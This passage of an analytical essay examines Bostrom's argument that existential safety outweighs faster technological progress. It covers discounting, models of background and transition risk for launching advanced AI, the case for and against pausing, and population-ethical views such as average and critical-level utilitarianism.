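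He also guessed that advancing all of human progress by a year might take roughly a year's work by everyone alive. If so, and if humanity's future would last a million years, that work is better spent on safety as long as it would lower existential risk by more than about one in a million. This estimate is little guide to the best opportunities on either side, which could be far better than the average, but it does compare what the same effort could achieve for speed and for safety.

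Speed could still matter more than a small cut in risk if value grew exponentially until the end, because the final years would then be enormously better than the average ones. With growth of 2 per cent a year, a one-year advancement would make every later moment about 2 per cent better. At an 80 per cent chance of survival, that would be worth as much as 1.6 percentage points of risk reduction. The break-even delay for a one-point reduction would fall from millions of years to about seven months.

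Such growth can't last, though, if value depends on the number of people. Bostrom's biological estimate for the Virgo Supercluster is about 10¹³ times the Earth's population. At 2 per cent a year, humanity would reach that number in about 1,500 years, but light takes more than a hundred million years to cross the supercluster. Ord suggested that growth might eventually follow the cube of time, like the volume of a sphere that expands at a steady speed. The final level would then be four times the average, so cutting risk by one percentage point would still justify about 2.5 million years of delay in a billion-year future.

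There is also a kind of speed whose value does grow with the length of the future. Ord calls it a speed-up: instead of moving progress forward once, it makes all later progress faster, so that humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101. With a fixed end date, a speed-up by a factor *γ_t* is worth

(*v_τ* − *v̄*) × (1 − 1/*γ_t*) × *τ*.

I doubt that this rescues the case for speed. If humanity spends nearly all of its future on a plateau, *v_τ* and *v̄* are almost equal and the formula gives a very small value. Ord also worried that anything able to speed up progress permanently would probably have happened sooner or later anyway. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it first probably caused only an advancement, bringing farming forward without changing whether it happened.

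### Whether progress brings the end closer

Economists commonly argue for faster progress on the grounds that life has been getting better, so reaching each stage a year earlier makes the future better on average. In his June 2024 essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord replied that this holds only if progress doesn't also bring forward humanity's end. The date of an end caused by an asteroid or the Sun burning out doesn't depend on progress, but faster progress may bring forward an end caused by a human invention.

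He compared the second case to an album on which the songs keep getting better. Skipping an early track gets you to the great ones sooner, but you hear one fewer good song overall. He thought economists had missed the problem because they often model an endless future, in which there is always more of the curve to bring forward.

Ord did not conclude that progress is bad. He declined to say which kind of ending is more likely, and he did not dispute the claim that progress is better than stagnation. He was open to advancing some kinds of progress ahead of others, but warned that if advancing everything is bad and advancing some parts is good, advancing only the remaining parts is probably even worse than advancing everything.

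The essay is a much greater threat to Bostrom's conclusion A, that delay is an enormous loss, than to his conclusion B, that safety comes first. Suppose a settled civilization would destroy itself a fixed number of years after it began. Starting later would not shorten its life, and humanity would have some extra years at today's level. Delay is a great loss only to the extent that outside events, such as galaxies receding and stars burning out, determine when the future ends. Reducing the chance of failure before settlement is valuable either way.

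One reply is that progress could lengthen the future by protecting people from natural disasters. Ord thought natural risk was too low for this to help much. The fossil record suggests that this risk is below one in a thousand per century, while progress seems to have introduced larger risks. Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster development typically lowers the total risk, which would mean that speeding up improves safety.

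A more promising reply accepts Ord's framework and asks how much is at stake in each case. Let *q* be the probability that the end date is fixed. An advancement has positive expected value when

*q* × (*v_τ* − *v₀*) > (1 − *q*) × *v₀*,

which simplifies to *q* > *v₀* / *v_τ*. Ord himself noted that if the final years are ten times as good as the present ones, a 10 per cent chance of a fixed end date is enough, and he called this a promising way to save the case for progress. With Bostrom's biological estimate, and value in proportion to population, a chance of one in ten trillion would do, provided the population was still that large at the end.

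*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a reply to Ord on Substack, also gives priority to worlds with a fixed end date. It argues that a civilization that destroys itself probably did so early, before it had spread far or learned to govern itself well, so most of the value lies in worlds where humanity lasts until something external stops it. It concludes that if both kinds of world are equally likely, we should speed up progress, because that works best in the more valuable kind.

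I think this conclusion is roughly right, but it rests on the wrong comparison. In a world that destroys itself, an advancement loses only a year at today's level, however long that world would have lasted, so the world's total value doesn't matter here. The essay concedes that we should slow down if self-destruction is fifteen times as likely and worlds with a fixed end are only ten times as valuable. By Ord's formulas, those odds would still favour an advancement if the final years of the worlds with a fixed end were more than sixteen times as good as the present ones.

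The essay also concedes that speeding up may make self-destruction more likely, and this concession is more damaging. In a billion-year future with a high plateau, a one-year advancement gains about a billionth of the total value, so hurrying does more harm than good if it adds more than about one in a billion to existential risk. Even if the reply to Ord succeeds, it shows only that speed is worth having when it leaves risk unchanged.

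### What discounting does to the result

All these calculations give a happy year in the distant future the same weight as one today, but many economists would give it less. A pure discount rate, written *ρ*, reduces the weight of well-being by a fixed proportion for each year we wait for it, just because it comes later.

With a constant amount of well-being per year and a very long future, the expected value of starting after *d* years becomes

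*p* × *k* × *e*^(−*ρd*) / *ρ*.

The break-even delay for a gain of Δ in the probability of survival is then about Δ / (*p* × *ρ*), with 1/*ρ* replacing *T*. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, a future of a billion years counts for no more than a hundred undiscounted years. The table assumes that *p* is close to 1 and that the future lasts a billion years.

| Pure discount rate per year | Delay worth accepting for one percentage point | Risk as bad as a year's delay |
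|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million years | 1 in a billion |
| 0.0001% | 10,000 years | 1 in a million |
| 0.1% | 10 years | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 year | 1 in 100 |
| 3% | 4 months | 3 in 100 |

At 1 per cent, a five-year delay has to reduce existential risk by about five percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone might reasonably think a particular precaution falls short of that. Speed and safety then have to be traded off against each other, and Bostrom's rule that safety always takes priority no longer follows.

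This seems to conflict with Bostrom's remark that some discounting would leave the conclusion intact, but he made that remark while defending conclusion A, before he turned to risk. The remark is plausible for conclusion A because discounting increases the share of value that a year's delay loses, and the total can still be huge if settlement isn't too far away. For conclusion B, it holds only at very low discount rates. Cutting risk by a percentage point still outweighs any delay people could realistically cause at a rate of 0.0001 per cent, but not at 1 per cent.

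However, discounting doesn't always favour speed. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models economic growth and extinction risk from advanced AI, includes a case in which extinction risk rises with consumption. A higher discount rate is "a double-edged sword" in this case, presumably because it shrinks both the later benefits of growth and the later losses from extinction. If extra consumption also loses value quickly as people get richer, the model's planner will accept very little extinction risk, no matter how much faster growth becomes.

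### Whether later lives should count for less

Some common reasons for discounting are separate from pure time preference. A pound today is worth more than a pound in fifty years because its owner can invest it, and because people in fifty years will probably be richer and need it less. Ord accepts these as good reasons to discount money, but they don't apply to well-being itself, the subject of his curve and Bostrom's argument.

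Another reason to discount benefits to future people is that those people may never exist, but *p* already includes the risk before settlement, so a discount rate that also covered it would count it twice. Ord also prefers to model risk explicitly because our choices can change it. A fixed rate would hide the risk that Bostrom wants people to reduce.

That leaves the claim that well-being matters less simply because it comes later. One argument for it is that people seem to feel this way, as when someone prefers one treat now to two later. Ord doubts that this is strong evidence, since experiments can hardly distinguish a considered preference from weakness of will. He also cites a 2003 study by Frederick as evidence that people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others, such as future generations. Ord sides with most moral philosophers, and with the economists Pigou,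 Ramsey and Harrod, in rejecting pure time preference.

A more technical argument for discounting, which Ord attributes to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, is that without it the value of an endless future may be infinite, and then we can't compare one such future with another. Ord avoids this by considering only futures that end, however late. He admits that the problem can return if we don't know when the end will come, because the expected value can be infinite even if every possible future is finite. But discounting doesn't always solve the problem either, since the sum can still be infinite if value grows faster than the discount rate. And the need for finite sums is only a reason to choose *some* rate above zero, which doesn't favour 1 per cent over a millionth of 1 per cent.

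Discounting is also attractive in practice because it stops speculation about the remote future from dominating every decision. I have some sympathy with this, because assumptions about the next billion years are very unreliable, but the method is crude. At 1 per cent a year, all 10³⁸ of Bostrom's simulated minds, if they were alive 10,000 years from now, would together count for less than one person today. If our estimates of the distant future are poor, it seems better to give those estimates less credence than to say that the people living then hardly matter.

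Perhaps the most intuitive defence of discounting is that we have stronger duties to people close to us, such as our own children, than to strangers in the far future. Even if that's right, it doesn't support a constant discount rate, because people a million years from now are as much strangers to us as people two million years from now. Only a discount that keeps compounding would change the break-even delay. If every distant life instead counted for a hundredth of a present one, the losses from delay and from permanent failure would both be a hundred times smaller, and the break-even delay would still be about ten million years.

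Someone who is unsure about the right discount rate can also reach nearly the same answer as someone who rejects discounting. Suppose she gives a 90 per cent probability to a rate of 1 per cent and a 10 per cent probability to a rate of zero, and averages the value of the future under the two rates. The undiscounted value is so much larger that it accounts for almost all of the average, and a one-point cut in risk is again worth a delay of nearly ten million years. This assumes that she can measure value on the same scale under both views, and that she should treat uncertainty about ethics like uncertainty about facts. Both assumptions are controversial, and someone who rejects them can still think that a one-point cut in risk does not justify a year's delay.

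## Whether delay makes catastrophe less likely

For a total utilitarian who does not discount the future, a lost year matters far less than even a small effect it has on humanity's chance of survival. Bostrom's conclusion B, that people should take the safer course, doesn't establish that the slower course is safer. Humanity already faces some danger every year, and a technology that would remove that danger does more good the sooner it arrives.

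### Background risk and transition risk

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares launching AI that far surpasses people to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. The patient has a small chance of dying each day without surgery, and these chances add up. He may die during the operation, but if he survives he can expect many more years.

The untreated disease stands for background risk, the yearly chance of catastrophe that continues while people postpone a dangerous step. This risk might come from nuclear war or engineered pandemics. The operation stands for transition risk, the one-off chance of catastrophe when people introduce a dangerous technology. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* called these "state" and "step" risks, and many economists use similar names.

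Delay adds background risk for as long as it lasts, and it reduces transition risk only if something happens in the meantime to make the transition safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies this to an AI company that slows down. The company makes the same advances over more months, so the danger from each advance stays the same while the danger from the models already in use lasts longer. Slowing down therefore increases the total risk unless the company learns something useful about safety in the extra months.

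### How long to wait

Binder proposed a minimal model of this choice in 2021, which Bostrom summarizes. Let *h* be the background risk per year and *x*(*t*) the transition risk if people take the step after *t* years. The chance of surviving both the wait and the step is

*e*^(−*ht*) × (1 − *x*(*t*)).

The model assumes that success ends the background risk and that failure ends humanity. It leaves out everything except the chance of success. A total utilitarian can accept that simplification because a few years' delay loses so little value.

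Suppose that safety work reduces the transition risk at a constant proportional rate *s*, from a starting level *x₀*. Waiting slightly longer lowers the first factor at the rate *h* and raises the second at the rate *s* × *x* / (1 − *x*). The two balance when

*x* = *h* / (*s* + *h*).

People should wait only while the transition risk is above that level. Reaching that level takes ln(*x₀* / *x*) / *s* years.

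To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the transition risk starts at 10 per cent, and safety work reduces the transition risk by 5 per cent a year. The chance of success is highest if people launch when the transition risk reaches about 2 per cent, after about 33 years. It is then 94.9 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if they launch at once. The fall in transition risk adds about eight percentage points to the chance of success, but the background risk over those 33 years removes about three.

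The table keeps the starting risk at 10 per cent and varies the other two numbers.

| Background risk per year | Yearly fall in transition risk | Launch when transition risk is at most | Wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5% | 0.2% | 78 years | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2.0% | 33 years | 94.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 9.1% | 2 years | 90.0% |
| 1% | 5% | 16.7% | none | 90.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 16.7% | none | 90.0% |
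| 0.1% | 1% | 9.1% | 10 years | 90.0% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.5% | 15 years | 98.0% |
| 1% | 20% | 4.8% | 4 years | 91.8% |

Launching at once is best if the world is already very dangerous or if safety work achieves very little. If the transition risk starts at 10 per cent, this holds whenever the yearly background risk is at least a ninth of the rate of safety progress. Very fast safety progress also shortens the best wait, because the risk soon becomes low enough to launch. At a yearly background risk of 0.1 per cent, the best wait is longest, at about 38 years, when safety work cuts the transition risk by about 2.5 per cent a year. Bostrom found the same pattern when he judged the timing by the lifespans of existing people.

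The value lost through delay barely affects these dates. Counting it has the same effect as adding 1/*T* to the annual background risk, where *T* is the length of the usable future in years. If that future lasts a billion years, the addition is one in a billion. So astronomical waste is practically never a reason for Bostrom's total utilitarian to hurry, though background risk is. But discounting the future at 1 per cent a year has the same effect as adding a percentage point to the annual background risk. In the illustrative case, someone who applied that rate and cared only about the future after the launch would launch immediately.

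The model probably exaggerates the case for haste by assuming that success removes all background risk. Risk that would continue after success is no reason to hurry, because people face it whether they wait or not. If success removed only half the background risk in the illustrative case, the best wait would be 46 years instead of 33. But Bostrom expects background risk to grow as people develop other powerful technologies, which would favour an earlier launch.

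The most uncertain number is *s*. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, and uses a scenario to show how much depends on it. The scenario uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which put the chance of losing control of AI at 75 per cent during an 18-month period of full-speed development. A regulator that promised to keep the monthly risk at about 1 per cent and to delay development by no more than a year could keep both promises only if safety research were at least 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes. Under one policy, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then repeats the full-speed path while still giving safety any computing power that path doesn't need. At the lowest productivity for which this policy keeps both promises, it leaves an 8 per cent risk. These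 figures are at least as uncertain as the judgments behind them, but they illustrate how a short delay could be very valuable if people used it well.

### When growth itself brings safety

Binder's model assumes that safety improves while the dangerous technology is delayed. Aschenbrenner, in the first version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), suggested that safety may depend on economic growth. He thought humanity might be in a "time of perils", in which faster growth raises risk at first but improves the chance of surviving in the long run. He also allowed that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk rises quickly as the economy grows and research soon yields less and less.

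The later version by Aschenbrenner and Trammell begins with a world in which the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. If *X* is the total area under the curve of risk over time, the chance of surviving for ever is *e*^(−*X*). Faster progress means less time at each level, which shrinks the area. If the curve doesn't fall fast enough, the area is infinite and catastrophe is certain. A temporary burst of speed then makes no difference, but permanently faster progress can sometimes make the area finite and survival possible. Faster progress therefore never lowers the chance of survival in this model. Stopping for good at any level with some risk, however small, makes catastrophe certain. A return to the world of 1924 might lower the risk for a while, but humanity would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

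This alone gives no reason to expect that risk will ever fall. Aschenbrenner and Trammell's reason is that richer societies should be willing to spend more on safety. As people get richer, another pound of consumption adds less to their lives, while survival becomes worth more. A planner who weighs the two lets risk rise at first, then spends so much on safety that it falls. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution.

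The result holds only under two conditions. First, safety spending must be effective enough that a society could reduce risk by holding consumption constant and devoting all further growth to safety. Second, the value of extra consumption must fall quickly enough as consumption rises. Economists usually measure how quickly it falls with a number written *γ*. If *γ* is 1 or less, the planner never reduces risk fast enough, and catastrophe is certain eventually.

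In their simulation, *γ* is 1.5, technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the present risk is 0.1 per cent a year. The risk rises for about another 25 years before it falls, and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving in the long run. A sudden leap of ten years in all technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. For a billion-year future, the break-even formula equates this gain with about 11 million years of delay, whereas the leap itself saves only ten years. If the model is right, people should speed up because it is safer, and the benefit of arriving early is negligible by comparison.

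Aschenbrenner and Trammell give a counterexample to their own conclusion. In it, some protective factor, such as better institutions, improves with time regardless of technology, so risk is proportional to the level of technology divided by (1 + *t*)². If technology grows like the square root of 1 + *t*, total risk is finite and humanity may survive. If it grows in proportion to 1 + *t* or faster, total risk is infinite and humanity certainly won't survive, because acceleration brings the danger forward without the protection. The disagreement with Binder's model is therefore about where safety comes from. Delaying the dangerous technology helps if safety comes from time and dedicated work, but if safety comes from general progress and wealth, delaying progress delays safety as well.

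Transition risk weakens the case for speed further. If each new technology carries a fixed risk however quickly people develop it, going faster brings the risk sooner without changing the total. If developing many at once makes each more dangerous, going faster raises the total. Good policy can offset this in the model, partly because one safety measure can protect against several dangers. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works this way, but every laboratory still needs its own safety equipment. Aschenbrenner and Trammell write in the abstract of their December 2025 version that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". This is a reason not to stop growth, but it doesn't show that the present rate is too slow.

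The assumption that societies spend more on safety as they get richer is also doubtful. In a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objects that countries develop dangerous technology for fear of falling behind or being conquered, however rich they are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that the danger from advanced AI depends partly on market structure and on the institutions that influence how developers choose between speed and safety. Aschenbrenner and Trammell acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could make slower development safer.

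### When stopping is safe

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers when society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop, given that AI might bring both faster growth and extinction. In his model, as Bostrom describes it, a utilitarian planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, which ends when the planner stops the AI.

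A simplified version of the model shows why the answer depends so much on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, at a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year, and that a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption. The planner cares only about people's standard of living when the AI stops and the chance that they are alive to enjoy it. The best time to stop is after 50 years if *γ* is 1, with a total extinction risk of 39 per cent, but after six years if *γ* is 2, with a risk of 6 per cent.

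A high *γ* therefore favours stopping soon in this model, while in Aschenbrenner and Trammell's it makes growth lead to safety. These results are compatible because Jones's planner can stop in a safe world and Aschenbrenner and Trammell's cannot. Jones's planner is also trying to raise living standards for a given population, whereas Bostrom's total utilitarian wants to preserve the chance of a vastly larger one and so has even less reason to accept extinction risk for the sake of consumption. Jones's planner accepts much more risk if AI also helps people live longer.

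Jones asks how long to run a dangerous technology, and Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model to ask whether to pause first. An August 2025 correction to the post fixed an error that had made the code find a local optimum instead of the best option overall. With the corrected code, pausing is the best option in some cases.

### The case that delay is the greater danger

Writers who favour faster technology use the argument about background risk. *AI acceleration*, in the newsletter Faster, please!, cites Aschenbrenner and Trammell's paper and tells policymakers that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all." It argues by analogy that people who climb a dangerous ladder slowly spend more time on each rung. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay in a business newsletter, concludes from the same paper that waiting compounds risk instead of eliminating it.

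These writers accept that survival matters enormously and claim that speed protects it. Conclusion B does not refute their argument, which differs from the one Bostrom's imagined utilitarian would make after reading only conclusion A. But *Strategy* goes too far in treating an argument against stopping for ever as an argument against any pause. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, a five-year pause adds about half a percentage point of risk. If the transition risk starts at 10 per cent and falls by a twentieth of its level each year, the same pause removes more than two percentage points.

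The paper also gives opponents of regulation less support than they might think. Aschenbrenner and Trammell say that nothing in it supports the view that society should never sacrifice much consumption for safety, which the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto could suggest. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it leads to severe regulation sooner.

Other claims about the danger of waiting are easier to test against Binder's formula. The forum post *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that people must either make advanced AI go well or "wait for the asteroid to hit". Asteroids are a poor reason to hurry because natural extinction risk is very low. Aschenbrenner and Trammell cite an estimate that it totals less than one in 870,000 per year. If that were the only background risk, the best wait in the illustrative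 case would be about 170 years.

The post also quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who put the chance that without AI "we end up dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century at more than 50 per cent. That figure includes national decline on Venezuela's scale, which is not an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. If all of it were existential risk, it would amount to at least 0.7 per cent a year, enough to justify launching immediately at a 10 per cent transition risk. If only half of a 50 per cent chance were existential, the best wait would be 12 years.

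Nora Belrose, also quoted there, worries that a world government strong enough to ban AI might become a permanent tyranny. This is a serious objection to some pauses, because enforcing the delay would add to background risk.

The history of nuclear power provides evidence for both sides. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, another forum post, argues that opposition to nuclear power led to more coal burning, since the demand for energy remained. Delaying one technology can leave people relying on something worse. *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* replies that regulation of nuclear power probably did slow American growth, but that the 45 years since have hardly been catastrophic. That reply is weak against a claim about small yearly risks, because humanity would have about a 73 per cent chance of getting through 45 years even with a background risk of 0.7 per cent a year.

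### Changing the order of technologies

In most of the models above, people can only move faster or slower along a fixed path. Bostrom proposed in 2002 that they could also try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, which he called differential technological development. In Binder's model, this could lower the transition risk at any given date. If early safety work halved the starting risk in the illustrative case, people could launch after 19 years instead of 33, with a 96 per cent chance of success instead of 95.

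Aschenbrenner and Trammell agree that favoring some technologies over others can work better than changing the overall speed. Their example is supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that make pathogens easier to engineer. Even *Strategy*, which opposes braking, says caution should take the form of "steering and reinforcement".

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes an AI company that divides its computing power between making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. In one scenario, the company moves some of the customers' share into safety research, mostly early on. Customers lose 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the period of rapid development, but every new capability still arrives on its original date. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent,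 or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial risk is lower.

Gan's example shows that safety work can reduce customers' consumption instead of slowing development. A 51 per cent chance of catastrophe remains, however, so the example doesn't show that delay is unnecessary. With a larger safety budget, customers give up less if some of the computing power also comes from capability research, but taking it from there does slow development.

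In practice, it is hard to know which technologies are protective. Gan notes that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research, and that legitimate safety research can make AI more capable. The right order for developing technologies is also open to dispute. People who fear AI most would hold it back until they know how to control it, but Bostrom points out that a well-controlled superintelligence could help defend against new bioweapons. If those weapons are coming anyway, delaying AI could mean facing them without that defense.

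## Whether it is a loss if happy people never exist

The choice between speed and safety doesn't depend on how much value each future life adds, as long as it adds some. If it isn't a loss when a happy person never exists, leaving galaxies empty wastes nothing, whether for a century or forever. The amount of value does matter when safety competes with causes such as treating malaria, which help people who are already alive.

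Bostrom's fourth premise is that each life worth living makes the outcome better, and that the amount it adds doesn't shrink when many other people are happy too. Whether this is true is a central question in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people.

### How much of the value has to add up

Bostrom was willing to weaken this premise, as long as some significant part of value keeps growing with the number of people. Each person's contribution can be very small because so many people could exist. Even if each life counted for only a millionth of its value under total utilitarianism, the 10³⁵ biological lives in Bostrom's 2014 estimate would count for as much as 10²⁹ lives at full value.

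The argument also depends on how fast value grows with population. If value grew with the square root of the population, 10³⁵ people would still be worth 3 × 10¹⁷ times as much as one person. If it grew with the logarithm, going from ten billion people to 10³⁵ would multiply value by only three and a half. Removing one percentage point of extinction risk would then be worth about 2.5 per cent of the value of the present population, and someone could reasonably think that better healthcare does more good for the same money.

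Someone who thinks that extra people matter less and less has even more reason than a total utilitarian to choose safety over speed. A delay removes a small share of the future's lives, and on her view the last lives to be added are worth the least. If value grows logarithmically with the number of lives, a delay that loses a billionth of them does less than a fiftieth of a billionth of the damage that permanent failure would do. She should therefore doubt conclusion A, that delay is an enormous loss, and she may also doubt that safety outranks every other cause.

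### The repugnant conclusion

The best-known objection to adding up well-being comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. If ten billion people have excellent lives, each at 100 on some scale of well-being, a total utilitarian has to say it would be better to have instead more than a hundred trillion people with lives barely worth living, each at 0.01, because their total well-being is higher. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. It follows no matter how good the excellent lives are, as long as the poor ones are worth living and there are enough of them.

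Some total utilitarians accept the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. They argue that nobody can picture a hundred trillion people, and that a life barely worth living sounds worse than it is, because by definition it contains more good than bad for the person who lives it.

A defender of Bostrom can also reply that his argument compares a future full of people with an empty one. If the settlers would live well, a person can reject the repugnant conclusion and still think it a great loss if they never exist. This is a good reply to the objection as an argument against settling space, but it doesn't defend total utilitarianism, which also ranks the ways of settling space. If a star could support either a few splendid lives or a huge number of lives barely worth living,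 a total utilitarian has to choose whichever gives the larger sum of well-being.

### Thresholds and averages

Critical-level utilitarians avoid the repugnant conclusion by setting a level of well-being, *c*, that a life must exceed to improve the world. A population of *n* people with average well-being *w* is worth *n* × (*w* − *c*). An empty universe is worth zero, as it is for a total utilitarian, but it is better than a universe full of people whose lives, though worth living, fall below *c*.

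This causes the view's main difficulty. Suppose *c* is 10. A million people in torment, at −50, are worth −60 million. Twelve million people with mildly good lives, at 5, are also worth −60 million, so thirteen million of them would be worse than the million in torment. Philosophers call this the strong sadistic conclusion. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2024) points out that a theory that simply adds up a number for each life has to imply either this or the repugnant conclusion. It can avoid both only by giving up something else many find attractive, such as the principle that any two outcomes can be compared.

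Bostrom assumed that a spacefaring civilization could provide the minimal conditions for a worthwhile life. With a positive critical level, those conditions would no longer be enough. If most settlers lived below *c*, the critical-level utilitarian would welcome any delay and prefer that settlement never happened.

Average utilitarians hold that the value of a world is the average well-being of everyone who ever lives in it. They cannot evaluate a universe in which nobody ever lives, because there is no well-being to average. If humanity dies out, there is still an average for the people who have lived, and survival would have been better only if later people had raised that average.

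Tarsney and Thomas show how little the number of people matters under average utilitarianism. In their example, ten billion people each have a well-being of 1. We can either raise them all to 2, or leave them as they are and create any number of new people at 1.5. A total utilitarian prefers creating new people if there are more than about 6.7 billion of them. An average utilitarian always prefers raising the existing people to 2, because the average would stay below 1.5 however many new people we created.

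The usual objection to average utilitarianism is that it can favor adding miserable people to the world. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) describes a world of ten extremely unhappy people. Adding an eleventh who is slightly less unhappy raises average happiness, so an average utilitarian has to call it an improvement.

Variable-value views, which the philosopher Thomas Hurka introduced in 1983, are a compromise between the total and average views. In the simplest version, the value of a world is its average well-being multiplied by a number that rises with the population but levels off. Such a view counts it as a real loss if a universe stays empty for ever, but almost all of the loss comes from the absence of the first people, and the thousandth settled galaxy may add next to nothing. The view fails Bostrom's condition because no part of the value keeps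 growing with the population. It also shares the average view's problem in large populations, where an extra person matters mainly through her effect on the average.

### The people in the background

Average and variable-value views seem to give little importance to the size of the future. Tarsney and Thomas found that these views give it more importance when there is a large "background population" that exists whatever we choose. This population might include past people, wild animals and distant aliens.

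The reason is simple for the average view. Suppose that the background consists of *N* individuals with average well-being *z*, and that a choice would add *n* people with average well-being *x*. The overall average then changes by

*n* × (*x* − *z*) / (*N* + *n*).

If *N* is much larger than *n*, the denominator is almost constant, so the change is proportional to *n* × (*x* − *z*). This is the critical-level formula, with the background average as the critical level. If the background population is large enough, an averagist therefore ranks outcomes like a critical-level utilitarian, and doubling the number of new people doubles the difference they make.

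In the example with ten billion people at 1, if the alternative to raising them to 2 is to create a trillion people at 1.5, a small background population of about 3.4 billion lives with zero well-being is enough to make the averagist prefer creating the new people.

Tarsney and Thomas proved similar results for variable-value views and for many egalitarian ones. The egalitarian views come to agree with prioritarianism, which adds up well-being but gives more weight to that of the worse off. An exception is a view that gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight of the person just below them in well-being. In a large enough world, it gives absolute priority to the worse off.

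To estimate the real background, they assumed that at least 100 billion mammals were alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out, and that a tenth of them died each year. Over 66 million years, that makes about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals. Counting all vertebrates over the last 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. Weighting each mammal by its lifespan and the number of neurons in its cortex reduces the mammal total to about 10¹³, still a thousand times the present human population.

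They then asked how much of its own well-being the present generation should give up to reduce existential risk. They assumed that ten billion people live today with a well-being of 1 each, that 10¹⁷ future people would have a well-being of 2 each and never leave Earth, that the background average well-being is zero, and that the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent. The table converts their results into the reduction in risk that would justify giving up 1 per cent of present well-being.

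| View | Background population | Reduction in risk worth 1 per cent of present well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 1 in 200 |
| Average | 10¹³ | 1 in 400,000 |
| Average | 10²⁰ | 1 in 2 billion |
| Critical-level, with *c* at zero | Any | 1 in 2 billion |

With a background population of 10¹³, an averagist cares a lot about extinction, but making the future ten times as large would hardly change how much she cares. Her concern grows in proportion to the size of the future only if the background is larger still. Earth's past animals are far too few for that if the future could hold 10³⁵ people, so the background would have to include enormous numbers of aliens. Tarsney and Thomas note that the whole universe seems to be at least 100 times as large as the part humans could ever reach, so if advanced civilizations are common, nearly all of them are beyond our reach and belong to the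 background. They admit that this is speculative.

The average well-being of the background is just as uncertain, and how an averagist judges human survival depends on it. Small animals that mostly die young probably have an average near zero, or a little below, which would make the averagist almost a total utilitarian. But if the background consists mainly of flourishing alien civilizations, even a good human future might lower the average, and the averagist would then have to regard human survival as a change for the worse.

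An averagist could refuse to count individuals whom present choices can't affect, such as the dead and the very distant. Tarsney and Thomas reply with a case in which two people who share this view and know all the facts make decisions one after the other. The earlier one creates a person at welfare level −1 instead of a person at 0, only because the person at −1 will still be alive when the later one decides. To avoid a low average, the later one then creates three people at 5 instead of one at 6. Both would have preferred an outcome with the three people at 5 and the person at 0.

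The result also weakens one of the main reasons for being an averagist. If the background population is large and its average welfare is zero, an averagist must accept that adding a vast number of barely worthwhile lives can be better than adding a smaller number of excellent ones. This is very close to the repugnant conclusion, and Tarsney and Thomas find it nearly as hard to accept.

### Whether a loss has to be a loss for someone

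All these results concern views that rank worlds only by how many individuals live at each level of well-being. They don't apply to someone who also cares who those individuals are, and who thinks that nobody is worse off for never existing. Caviola and colleagues quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's 1973 slogan for this thought: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

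People who agree with Narveson usually accept the procreation asymmetry, the view that it is bad to create someone whose life will be miserable but not good in itself to create someone whose life will be happy. On this view, an empty universe is no loss, and it is better than a universe with even one miserable life in it. The view's main difficulty is that it makes extinction look like an improvement, because a long future will almost certainly contain some miserable lives and the happy ones count for nothing.

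Johann Frick, one of the philosophers who dispute this inference, explains the asymmetry by comparing well-being to promises. People have a reason to keep the promises they make, but no reason to make promises just to keep them. Likewise, parents have a reason to ensure that any child they have lives well, but no reason to create a child just so that someone lives well. The comparison makes the asymmetry much less arbitrary. It doesn't remove the worry about extinction on its own, since having no children would also guarantee that no child lives badly. Frick has separately argued that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake. This is a reason to prevent extinction, but it needn't get stronger as people settle more galaxies.

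Neutrality is also hard to state consistently, as the philosopher John Broome has argued. Suppose a couple can have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with an even better life. If adding the child is exactly neutral, both outcomes with the child are as good as the outcome without. They must then be as good as each other, even though the child is better off in one of them. A defender of neutrality can reply that outcomes with and without the child can't be ranked. But then a wonderful future and a painless extinction might also be impossible to rank, in which case the defender couldn't clearly conclude that extinction loses nothing.

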